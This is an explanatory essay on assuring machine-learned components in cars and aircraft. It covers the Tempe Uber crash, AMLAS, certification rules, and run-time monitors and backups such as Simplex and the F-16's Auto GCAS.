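Suppose a carmaker tests two pedestrian detectors on the same 100,000 encounters. In 99,000 of them, someone uses a marked crossing by day. The car has usually already slowed, so only one miss in 1,000 leads to a collision. In the other 1,000, someone walks across a fast road at night, away from any crossing, and one miss in ten leads to a collision.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
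|---|---|---|
| Misses at crossings by day (99,000 encounters) | 99 | 594 |
| Misses away from crossings at night (1,000 encounters) | 400 | 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Expected collisions | 40.1 | 5.6 |

Detector A has the higher average accuracy but would cause about seven times as many collisions. Reporting the two conditions separately would reveal its weakness at night. But nobody could work out the number of collisions from the detector's results alone, because it also depends on how fast the car approaches, how well it brakes and whether anything else detects the pedestrian.

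An accuracy figure also leaves out the order of the errors. Suppose a detector labels one pedestrian ten times a second for five seconds and gets 45 of the 50 labels right. If all five errors come at the start, the remaining four and a half seconds of labels are consistent. If every tenth label is wrong, the longest consistent run lasts nine-tenths of a second. The difference matters little to software that keeps treating the pedestrian as the same object when the label changes. But software that discards an object's past movements whenever its label changes may never have enough history in the second case to predict where the pedestrian is going.

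A claim about a component has to include the assumptions it depends on about the rest of the system and its environment. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera works only if the workers' body heat shows through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. Adler and Klaes propose that each supplier write an assurance case stating what its component guarantees and what it needs from other components. The manufacturer then checks that every need has a matching guarantee. Reasoning from the parts to the whole is then sound, as long as nobody has left out an assumption.

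### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official investigation. Two journalistic accounts, *Blind Spot* from the education company DeepLearning.AI and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, add details of the last seconds before the crash.

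| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and labelled her a vehicle |
| After 5.6 | The label changed several times, to "unknown object" and "bicyclist" among others |
| 1.5 | The system took her for a stationary obstacle partly in its lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It determined that a collision was imminent, but held back braking for one second |
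| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The system alerted the operator and began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph |

The system detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. A car travelling at 45 mph can stop in about three seconds if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard but feasible on a dry road. But the software reset its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it lost the record of her movement. Streetsblog SF (2019) quotes the investigators' conclusion that, as the classification changed, the system "was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object". WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the design also did not account for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

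Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms. The design also ruled out emergency braking when it could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it, and left such cases to the operator. The car was travelling at 40 mph and was about 21 metres from Herzberg when the system determined that it would hit her. If the brakes had taken three-tenths of a second to engage, hard braking would have cut the impact speed to about 22 mph. That might not have saved her life, but pedestrians are much more likely to survive at that speed.

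Two other protections were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving, without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had also gone from two operators per car to one, according to Fortune (2019). The remaining operator was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact if she had been attentive. But the board also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber could have reviewed recordings of its operators at work but rarely did.

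This was a failure of combination even though the learned classifier performed badly. The classifier never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and a better one might have saved her. But wrong labels are normal for such components, and a safe design has to work despite them. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned classifiers on common tasks at between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. In this design, a wrong label erased the tracking history. Without that history, the system did not detect the danger until it was too late to stop, and it then relied on an operator who wasn't looking.

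Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, define a systemic failure as one caused by interactions between a system's components, or between the system and its environment. They argue that the traditional method of tracing the effects of faults in individual components is poorly suited to finding such failures. The delay before braking was not a fault in that sense, because it worked as its designers intended.

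Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The company also restored the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time, and left Volvo's braking available. Uber revised its software knowing what had gone wrong, so its claim about braking is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual crossing. The other changes are more reassuring because they don't depend on anticipating a particular mistake.

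### From a good record to trustworthy parts

If the operator had looked up and braked, Uber would have recorded the drive as miles without a crash, even though the software would have been no better.

The same uncertainty affects any system with a backup. Suppose a driverless shuttle has one dangerous failure per million miles. All three of these designs would produce that record:

| The learned component makes a dangerous error once in | Share of those errors that the backup misses | The shuttle fails once in |
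|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million miles |
| 100,000 miles | 1 in 10 | 1 million miles |
| 1 million miles | All (no backup) | 1 million miles |

Using the first design's component without the backup would make the shuttle fail a thousand times as often. To tell the designs apart, the operator has to record how often the backup stepped in, as well as how often the shuttle failed. If the backup is a person, that record is often incomplete. Pilots who use the runway camera as an extra check in clear weather will correct its small errors by looking out of the window, and few will report it, so after five years the camera might have no recorded errors and still be unfit to guide an aircraft in cloud.

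Reuse also depends on the part staying the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that many applications depend on large language models that another company maintains and may change without notice. After such a change, the application's earlier record partly reflects a model it no longer uses.

Easy conditions can also make a component look better than it is. Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. In 2026 they also carried passengers on freeways. On 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Fortune reported this in November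 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, along with the company's statement that no collisions or injuries had resulted.

The problem was hard to predict from the street record because the same mistake has different consequences on a freeway. With the same hard braking, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 60 metres from 65 mph. On a city street, a car that can't interpret a closure can usually stop and wait, which only annoys the drivers behind it. Stopping in a freeway lane may cause the crash the car was trying to avoid. A good record at low speed might therefore depend on the car being able to stop when confused, which is no longer safe at high speed.

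The incidents also don't show that Waymo's learned components are bad. They don't reveal whether the cars failed to see the closures, saw them but misunderstood them, or relied on an out-of-date map. Human drivers also enter closures by mistake, and a few incidents without injuries are weak evidence that the cars are more dangerous than people on freeways. California did not need to establish that before withdrawing permission for the conditions in which the cars had misbehaved. The city service continued, with more than half a million rides a week. The state acted on the cars' behaviour instead of waiting for enough crashes to estimate a rate, which would have exposed the public to the danger in the meantime.

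### Working from the system's hazards to the component

If neither kind of confidence transfers by itself, developers need a way to connect the two. The most fully worked-out method is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It derives what the learned component has to achieve from the hazards of the whole system.

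Take a car like the one in Tempe, where the hazard is hitting someone who crosses the road. At 45 mph, the car covers about 20 metres a second. Suppose its software needs one second of tracking to predict a path, its computer and brakes take another half second to respond, and it then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. From first sight of the pedestrian to standstill, the car travels

20 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 70 metres.

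So the detector has to report people reliably from at least 70 metres away. Two of the three terms depend on other components, and a change to either would change the detector's requirement. Engineers can use this result to work through the six stages. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Stage | What the engineers produce | For the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | A description of the component's role and surroundings, and the safety requirement that the system places on it | Report anyone in or near the road from 70 metres |
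| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | Place each person to within half a metre and never lose them for more than two images in a row, by day or night, in any posture |
| 3. Data | Requirements for the data, and separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Include many night crossings away from junctions, some with bicycles |
| 4. Model learning | A trained model, internal test results and a record of the design choices | Compare several networks and record why one was chosen |
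| 5. Verification | Evidence from data that the developers have not seen, or from formal proof | Test on roads and people absent from the development data |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the component inside the system, checks on its assumptions and a way to record its errors | Drive at moving dummies, and check that a changed label doesn't erase the tracking history |

Each stage also produces part of the assurance case, and engineers return to an earlier stage if a check fails. AMLAS covers only the learned component. In 2022, York published SACE, companion guidance for the whole system.

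The second stage, where engineers turn a statement about safety into numerical targets for a model, is the weakest. Suppose someone steps out in front of the car once every 10,000 miles, and the hazard analysis allows one resulting collision per 100 million miles. The car may then fail in only one such encounter in 10,000. On Adler and Klaes's figures, the classifier alone would fail between ten and a thousand times too often. Repeated images, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) have to make up the difference. How much they contribute depends on how often they all fail together, which engineers seldom know when they set the detector's target. AMLAS requires engineers to argue that their targets are sufficient but gives no formula for finding sufficient targets.

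Mistakes in the requirements also pass easily through the later stages. If nobody writes a requirement about pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing, the data may contain few of them, the network will learn little about them, and verification will succeed because it checks the network against the same incomplete requirements. The tests in the sixth stage might expose the gap if someone thinks to include a dummy that crosses the road away from a crossing.

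### Judging the parts or judging the whole

Aviation authorities certify the complete aircraft but also examine how developers built its parts. An equipment maker can have an instrument's design approved separately, under what the FAA calls a Technical Standard Order. This approval doesn't include permission to install the instrument. The installer must still show that it works safely in the particular aircraft, so a part's approval doesn't count as proof that the whole aircraft is safe.

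For driverless cars, regulators say less about the parts. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that the United States had no federal safety standards for automated driving, and that companies could choose whether to submit safety self-assessments to the government. It recommended making these assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads and having the government evaluate them. Other authorities have since moved towards judging the vehicle and its manufacturer through a safety case, audits and tests.

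The most ambitious attempt is a draft regulation on automated driving systems, on which the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026. Regulations the forum adopted in June 2020 took effect the following January, so on the same timetable this one would take effect in January 2027 at the earliest. Under the draft, the authority would audit how the manufacturer manages safety, examine its safety case, and check its claims on test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer would also have to monitor its cars in service and report what it found. The European Union has had a regulation with a similar structure since 2022.

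UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020 and now in its third edition (2023), sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the case must either address or justify leaving out, and it calls for independent assessment. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe a particular road test.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, guides carmakers in deriving safety requirements for AI components from those of the vehicle, much as AMLAS does. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO publishes before there is enough agreement for a full standard, and no law requires carmakers to follow this one. It complements two earlier standards: ISO 26262, on faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, on functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken. Burton and McDermid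 point out that manufacturers following ISO 21448 have to argue that few unknown hazards remain, but that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for "few".

Judging the whole system has clear advantages when some of its components are learned. The authority doesn't have to trace a requirement into a network's weights, and road tests can reveal bad combinations that no inspection of a single part would find. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much inspection of the parts can miss, since its flight-control software met its requirements. But evidence about a whole car takes much longer to gather, and it may not show why the car is safe. That becomes a problem as soon as the manufacturer replaces a sensor, retrains a network or asks to operate in a new city.

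Aviation has little choice but to examine a system's parts, because its worst failures are too rare to measure by flying. The approach used for road vehicles is better suited to failures that happen often enough to count.

### A lower level for a safer whole

EASA already has one policy under which a benefit to the whole aircraft reduces what it asks of a part. Certification has generally counted the harm that equipment might do if it fails, but not the accidents it prevents. EASA's *Net Safety Benefit* (2021) allows some credit for prevention. If equipment clearly makes flying safer, EASA may lower its development assurance level by one step, for example from B to C. Three conditions apply:

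- The aircraft must be a single-engine aeroplane or a small helicopter, within certain classes.
- The equipment must address a safety concern that EASA has listed in its annual review or in the European safety plan.
- The change must not extend what the aircraft is allowed to do, for example from flying by sight to flying on instruments.

Each failure keeps the same severity class and permitted probability, and only the rigour of development changes. EASA will not accept Level D for a catastrophic failure condition, and may add restrictions if Level D software must protect against a hazardous one. An internal board decides each case and can refuse any credit.

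The 2021 policy is not binding and does not mention AI. According to mefby, the proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper would extend the idea to AI, again with a one-level reduction and a board decision. The proposal, as mefby describes it, would exclude the most catastrophic failure conditions, which is stricter than the 2021 text, and set a minimum level for every component.

The argument for relaxing the rules is that strict rules for a part can make the whole fleet less safe. Suppose light aircraft have ten landing accidents per million flights, and the runway camera would prevent three of them. Its own errors would cause 0.1 accidents if it is developed to Level C and 0.5 at Level D. An aircraft would then have 7.1 accidents per million flights with the Level C camera and 7.5 with the Level D camera. But if only a tenth of owners buy the Level C camera because it is expensive, while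 60% would buy the cheaper one, the fleet has 9.7 accidents per million flights under the strict rule and 8.5 under the relaxed one. EASA makes the same argument without the numbers, noting that the cost of showing compliance often keeps useful equipment out of small aircraft.

The case against is that the benefit may not appear. If pilots with the camera attempt landings in worse weather, their accident rate without its help might be 15 instead of ten. The camera would still prevent 30% of those accidents, leaving 10.5, but its own errors would bring the total to 11, which is higher than the original ten. EASA's third condition limits what the approval permits, but it does not control what pilots feel able to try. EASA also concedes that its assessments of benefit are qualitative and "somewhat subjective". There is a precedent in computer-aided mammography, whose expected benefit failed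 to appear in ordinary clinics.

The effect of the credit on learned components depends on which level reduction it allows. Going from Level C to Level D removes evidence about the code, which is a small loss for a network. The loss would be more serious if the reduction also relaxed the checks on data and generalisation. Going from Level B to Level C could matter more, because EASA initially accepts learned components only up to Level C. If EASA applied that limit after the reduction, the credit might allow components that EASA would otherwise reject.

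EASA told aviation authorities in September 2026 that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The policy is consistent with this only if the expectations apply to the aircraft and not the component. On that reading, the policy seems defensible for equipment that advises the pilots of small aircraft, provided that someone later checks whether accidents have fallen. But accepting a component for one use shouldn't count towards accepting it for another. If a camera is accepted at a lower level because it helps weekend pilots in clear weather, that does not support its use in an air taxi.

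### When one network does the driving

All this assumes that a system has distinct parts. The car in Tempe had separate software for detecting objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's own path. In end-to-end driving, a single network turns camera images into a path, or even into steering and braking commands. Tesla and the British company Wayve have built systems that work largely this way. Burton and McDermid left end-to-end learning out of their 2023 proposals because it raises "a raft of open issues".

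One benefit of an end-to-end network is that it has fewer interfaces between components where failures can occur. Engineers don't have to decide whether to discard an object's history when its label changes, because the network need not use labels. It can learn directly that something is moving across the road without classifying it. The weakest step in AMLAS, deriving the network's requirements from the car's, also becomes smaller, because both requirements are almost the same, to drive without hitting anyone.

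Quick tests of individual components lose much of their value when a learned network drives the car. Engineers can check a detector against stored, labelled images, but they can't check steering the same way because there is no single correct way to steer through a busy junction. As with any learned controller, they have to let the network drive and count failures of the whole car.

Developers can gain some insight by training the network to output what it detects alongside its driving commands. Those detections might be accurate but have little influence on the driving. A network could correctly mark a pedestrian on a display while its braking depends on something else, such as whether the car in front is slowing. To test this, engineers would have to alter the network's internal information about the pedestrian and see whether the car's path changes. Crash investigators would face the same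 difficulty. In Tempe they could read the sequence of labels and see where the processing went wrong, but the internals of an end-to-end network are mostly numbers with no agreed meaning.

The distinction between system and component still applies, but it now separates the network from everything else it depends on, including cameras, brakes, speed limits, a map of where it may operate and often a person. Tesla sells its system to private owners for use under a driver's supervision, so the miles they cover are evidence about the network and the driver together. A network that makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles could have an excellent record if drivers caught nearly all of these errors, but that record would be weak evidence of how the network would drive without a driver present.

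Aviation's scheme would be harder to apply to such a design. An applicant can now give the runway camera a limited role and leave the critical functions to conventional equipment, which has its own, stricter level. If one network found the runway, judged the wind and landed the aircraft, a serious error in any of those tasks could be catastrophic. EASA gives no credit for protection inside a learned component, so the entire network would need Level A, well above the present limit.

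## Bounding a learned component with monitors and backups

An applicant who can't show that a network meets Level A may be able to pair it with simpler equipment that does. This equipment monitors the aircraft and takes over when the network is about to cause an accident. The authority can then examine the simpler equipment thoroughly and the network less closely. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly and relies on the architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

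The idea came from control engineering. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces it to a 1998 paper by Seto and others on the "Simplex architecture", which Sha applied to aerospace in 2001 as a way of using "simplicity to control complexity". *ASTM F3269* explains the standard it is named after, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the American standards organisation ASTM wrote mainly for unmanned aircraft.

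### The parts and the switching rule

The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function, and the other parts have to be trustworthy. The table uses the standard's first worked example, a system that stops a fighter aircraft from hitting the ground.

| Part | Job | In terrain avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal conditions | The pilot |
| Input manager | Rejects sensor data that are invalid or inconsistent | Checks position, speed and height |
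| Safety monitor | Decides when to intervene | Projects a recovery path over a terrain map |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Connects the pilot or the recovery autopilot |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe, with less ambition | Rolls the wings level and pulls up |

The pilot is listed as the untrusted part because, as ASTM notes, even a licensed pilot may be disoriented or unconscious. A neural network could replace the pilot in the table without changing the other rows.

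The monitor must switch to the backup before the aircraft breaks a limit, because by the time it does, the backup may be unable to help. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes between admissible states, which satisfy every safety limit now, and recoverable states, from which the backup would keep the system within those limits indefinitely. If a car is two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

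*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a switching rule based on this distinction. At each step, the monitor checks whether the aircraft would still be recoverable if the complex controller's command ran for one more interval and the backup then took over permanently. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

This gives a short proof of safety. The aircraft starts in a recoverable state, and every command that the monitor allows or the backup issues leads to another recoverable state, so the aircraft never leaves the recoverable set. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller chooses its commands, so it holds for any network, including a retrained one.

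This approach depends on the monitor receiving the aircraft's true state, on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves, and on the monitor and backup working correctly.

### The last safe moment to pull up

Suppose an aircraft is diving towards flat ground at V = 250 metres a second, at an angle γ of 45 degrees. The backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at n = 5 times the force of gravity. Rolling and building up that force take τ = 2 seconds, during which the dive continues. The height needed is

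H = V sin γ × τ + V²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g) + b,

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared and b is a buffer for errors in the sensors and the terrain map. The first term is the height lost before the pull-up, here 354 metres. The second is the height lost while the path curves back to level, 467 metres. (The formula holds the speed constant and slightly overstates the loss in the curve.) With a buffer of 50 metres, the monitor has to act by 870 metres.

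The aircraft is descending at 177 metres a second. If it is at 2,000 metres, it would hit the ground in 11.3 seconds, and the last safe moment to switch to the backup is in 6.4 seconds. At 600 metres it would still be flying normally, more than three seconds from impact, but this backup could no longer prevent a crash.

The threshold depends on the aircraft's state, so the monitor has to recalculate it continually. In a 60-degree dive, for example, it rises to about 1,280 metres. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this method, which simulates the backup's path in flight, from calculating the whole set of recoverable states beforehand. Simulating in flight works better for complicated aircraft and changing surroundings, but a long predicted path is more sensitive to errors in the model.

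### Coverage and assurance levels

ASTM requires designers to find every operating point at which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and every point at which some backup can keep the aircraft safe. The system may operate only where both are possible. Designers must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and provide a way to detect failures in the protective parts.

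Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the complex function would have needed Level A, the monitor, the switch and the backup need it too. The method saves effort only if these parts are much simpler than the function they protect. Engineers can trace a rule about height and speed from requirement to code, and the pull-up involves a handful of numbers that they can analyse over their whole range.

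The standard calls the complex function "unassured" and allows it to include car parts and commercial software with no aviation evidence. Airliner designers would have less freedom under ARP4754A, the FAA-recognised guidance on aircraft systems. It lets applicants divide protection against a catastrophic failure between independent parts, with one at Level A and the others no lower than Level C. A learned component would still need to reach Level C, which is also EASA's current limit.

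Run-time assurance makes updates much easier because, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers needn't repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes. One of ASTM's examples, contributed by an FAA software specialist, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with the human pilot as a second backup. The example illustrates the architecture and is not an approved design. But run-time assurance is one of the few arguments that could cover a component whose future settings nobody can examine.

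### How good the monitor has to be

Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and an undetected error would be catastrophic. If m is the probability that an error gets past both the monitor and the backup, the target of one catastrophe in a billion hours requires

10⁻³ × m ≤ 10⁻⁹, so m ≤ 10⁻⁶.

The protection must miss no more than one in a million of the controller's errors. Under the failure-free testing rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes about three million errors without a miss. Since the controller errs once in 1,000 hours, observing that many errors in service would take about three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system directly.

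The monitor helps because engineers can establish its quality in another way. A terrain monitor uses only the aircraft's height, speed and direction, so it doesn't matter whether a bad command came from a strange image or a confused pilot. Engineers can run simulations from millions of dangerous states, or prove that the recovery works across a region of them. When a monitor has to detect misleading images, the cause does matter, and artificial errors are useful only as far as they resemble real ones.

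The multiplication also assumes that errors and misses have separate causes. Let β be the share of the controller's errors whose cause also disables the protection, for example a frozen height sensor that both of them read. The catastrophic rate becomes

10⁻³ × [β + (1 − β)m].

| Share of errors with a common cause (β) | Catastrophes per hour, with m at 10⁻⁶ | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
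| None | 10⁻⁹ | Meets it |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10⁻⁷ | 100 times too many |
| 1 in 100 | About 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 times too many |
| 1 in 10 | About 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 times too many |

Improving the monitor further hardly changes the last three rows. The frozen sensor would also violate the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

False alarms also reduce the time the learned controller spends in charge. If the monitor intervenes needlessly once in 100 hours, ten of every 11 interventions are false. In the traditional Simplex design, the backup then keeps control for good (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). On ten-hour flights, the backup would take over partway through about one flight in ten, and the learned controller would be in charge for about 95% of total flying time. If the monitor handed control back after a minute, that share would exceed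 99.9%, though a system that returns control too readily may switch repeatedly between the two controllers.

Every intervention also exposes the aircraft to the risks of the backup manoeuvre. If there is one false alarm every 100 hours, the manoeuvre can end in catastrophe no more than once in ten million uses. Otherwise, false alarms alone will cause more catastrophes than the target allows.

### Automatic recovery on the F-16

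The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in late 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

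Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third, because pilots could switch the system off. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off, and they would then lose its protection.

To find out what pilots would accept, a 1995 study had them dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery wouldn't count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 45-degree dive, 1.5 seconds is about 265 metres of height, so the monitor must act within a 265-metre band. The 50-metre buffer takes up less than a fifth of that band. Better maps and sensors let designers use a smaller buffer, which leaves more room to avoid both crashes and nuisance recoveries.

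The system also doesn't intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, or when it detects a fault in equipment it relies on. Hobbs and colleagues note that a faulty navigation sensor could cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple monitor can rescue an aircraft from an untrusted controller, but not that a monitor alone can make an aircraft safe enough. Hobbs and colleagues report that test pilots trusted the system more once they knew that it was 98% reliable. If that means it misses one imminent collision in 50, it is a great help to a trained pilot who seldom needs it. But if it were backing up a learned controller that headed for the ground once in 1,000 hours, the aircraft would crash once in 50,000 hours, which is 20,000 times the rate allowed for an airliner.

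### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The US military has tested machine-learning agents by having them fly the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. DARPA, the American defence research agency, counted 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and, according to DARPA, never had to take over during the dogfights.

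The flights showed that engineers can test fast-changing learned software in a real jet if someone trustworthy can take control. The flights tested perception much less. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents.

Other researchers have tested automatic protection on the same aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 scenarios, flown over five flights, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on acceleration, altitude and position. The protection worked every time, but none of the flights used a learned controller. Fourteen successes out of 14 are by themselves consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence, so most of the assurance has to come from the mathematics behind the method.

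Work on combining the two is most advanced in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a similar filter over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulated X-62A heading towards another aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) specified automatic collision avoidance for a planned flight test of a neural network flying in formation, with a human safety pilot ready to take control at any time as a further backup.

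### When there is no safe backup

The proof needs a backup that can keep the system safe indefinitely. A car can often stop, and a drone that takes off vertically can land. An ordinary aeroplane has to keep moving, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest it could circle. But circling uses energy, and an electric air taxi can't rely on a backup that may need more flight time than its battery has left.

The runway camera has no safe backup close to the ground. At 100 metres the aircraft can abandon the approach and climb away, but at five metres in fog, with the engines near idle, it may sink onto the ground before it climbs. If it is beside the runway by then, neither continuing nor climbing is safe.

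Supporters of run-time assurance can reply that ASTM already forbids operating where no backup exists. This answers the safety concern, but the rule limits what the learned component may do. The camera could guide the aircraft only down to the lowest height from which it can still climb safely, and something else would have to provide the landing. The problem is worse for an adaptive controller meant for damaged aircraft, because its backup would also have to fly the damaged aircraft, and a conventional controller that could do so would make the adaptive one unnecessary.

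### Whether the monitor removes the benefit

If a learned controller is useful because it flies closer to the limits than a conventional one, a cautious monitor would intervene just when the controller becomes useful. For example, a terrain monitor might remove most of the advantage of an autopilot that learned to fly low through valleys, but it would barely affect one that learned to save fuel in cruise.

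Singletary and colleagues reduce the cost by blending commands instead of switching between them. Their filter sends the aircraft

(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the backup's command.

λ is zero far from any limit, and the pilot notices nothing. λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of the recoverable set, so the pilot keeps partial control near the limit and feels no sudden jolt.

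A more capable backup would also help, since it can recover from more states and so needn't intervene as early, but capable controllers are hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids verifying the backup in advance by checking its plans while the system runs. At each step the backup proposes a complete sequence of commands that ends somewhere safe. The system stores each sequence that passes the check, and if a later one fails, it carries out the last one stored. In a simulated group of F-16s controlled by neural networks, this method provably prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The guarantee now depends on the checker predicting the paths of all the aircraft correctly and in time.

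Neither improvement makes up for a bad learned component. If the network made a dangerous error every hour, the protection would have to catch all but one error in a billion, and the backup would do much of the flying. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

### Checking whether the runway is there

Perception is the most serious difficulty. The terrain monitor works because it has trustworthy measurements of the aircraft's state, but the runway camera is itself meant to supply such a measurement. If the camera's estimate of the runway's position is off by 300 metres, the autopilot will fly a smooth approach to the wrong place, and a monitor that checks only speed, angle and acceleration will not detect the error.

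Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments for the British defence ministry's laboratory. The templates divide a monitor into three guards, which cover the environment, the component's health and its behaviour. Engineers using the templates also write down the reasons a claim might be false, which are called defeaters. For the runway camera, one defeater would be that dirt on the lens misleads both the network and the guard.

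*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) lists checks that a vision-based landing system could apply to its network, including the network's confidence score, the geometry of its output, and comparison with other navigation equipment. These checks differ greatly in which errors they can detect.

The confidence score is the weakest monitor because it comes from the network being monitored. A network that mistakes a motorway for a runway may still give a high confidence score.

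Geometry gives a monitor a better way to check the network's output. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation account for only six unknowns. That leaves two constraints for checking whether the corners are consistent, and more if the aircraft measures its orientation separately. One misplaced corner will usually violate these constraints. But if the network picks out a parallel taxiway of similar proportions, all four corners may be consistent and still be wrong.

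An independent sensor can catch some of these consistent errors. If the camera puts the aircraft 300 metres too far back along a normal three-degree approach, its estimated position will be about 16 metres too high. A radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below, would reveal this over flat land. Over a valley or an embankment, the monitor would also need a good terrain map. The altimeter wouldn't catch the taxiway error, because the taxiway is at the same height as the runway, but satellite positioning probably would.

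If satellite positioning is accurate and reliable enough to expose every dangerous camera error, it could guide the landing itself, and the aircraft may not need the camera. The camera could serve as a backup for when satellite signals are jammed, but its monitor would not work then either.

It is better to compare the two and continue only while they agree. If each gives a dangerously wrong position on one approach in 10,000, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong together on only one approach in 100 million, and even then they would have to agree on the same wrong position for the approach to continue. The aircraft would abandon about two approaches in 10,000 because of disagreements. This is worthwhile wherever the aircraft can safely climb away, but a disagreement doesn't show which of the two is right, so the comparison doesn't help an aircraft that has to land.

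Another kind of monitor, the out-of-distribution detector, estimates whether an image resembles the training data, so that the system can reject unfamiliar ones. The Stanford runway network's detector ranked pictures with a runway above those without in about 96% of pairs, which is far below what a monitor needs. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 1% of the images with a runway would let through about 44% of those without. At 20 images a second, even that threshold would raise a false alarm about every five seconds. Combining successive images helps less than it would if the detector's errors were independent, because they tend to occur together.

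Unfamiliarity also predicts error only roughly. The network may correctly interpret a runway with fresh paint but make a mistake on a scene that looks like hundreds in its training set. These detectors seem useful as one check among several for keeping a component out of conditions nobody tested, but they can't achieve the one-in-a-million miss rate by themselves.

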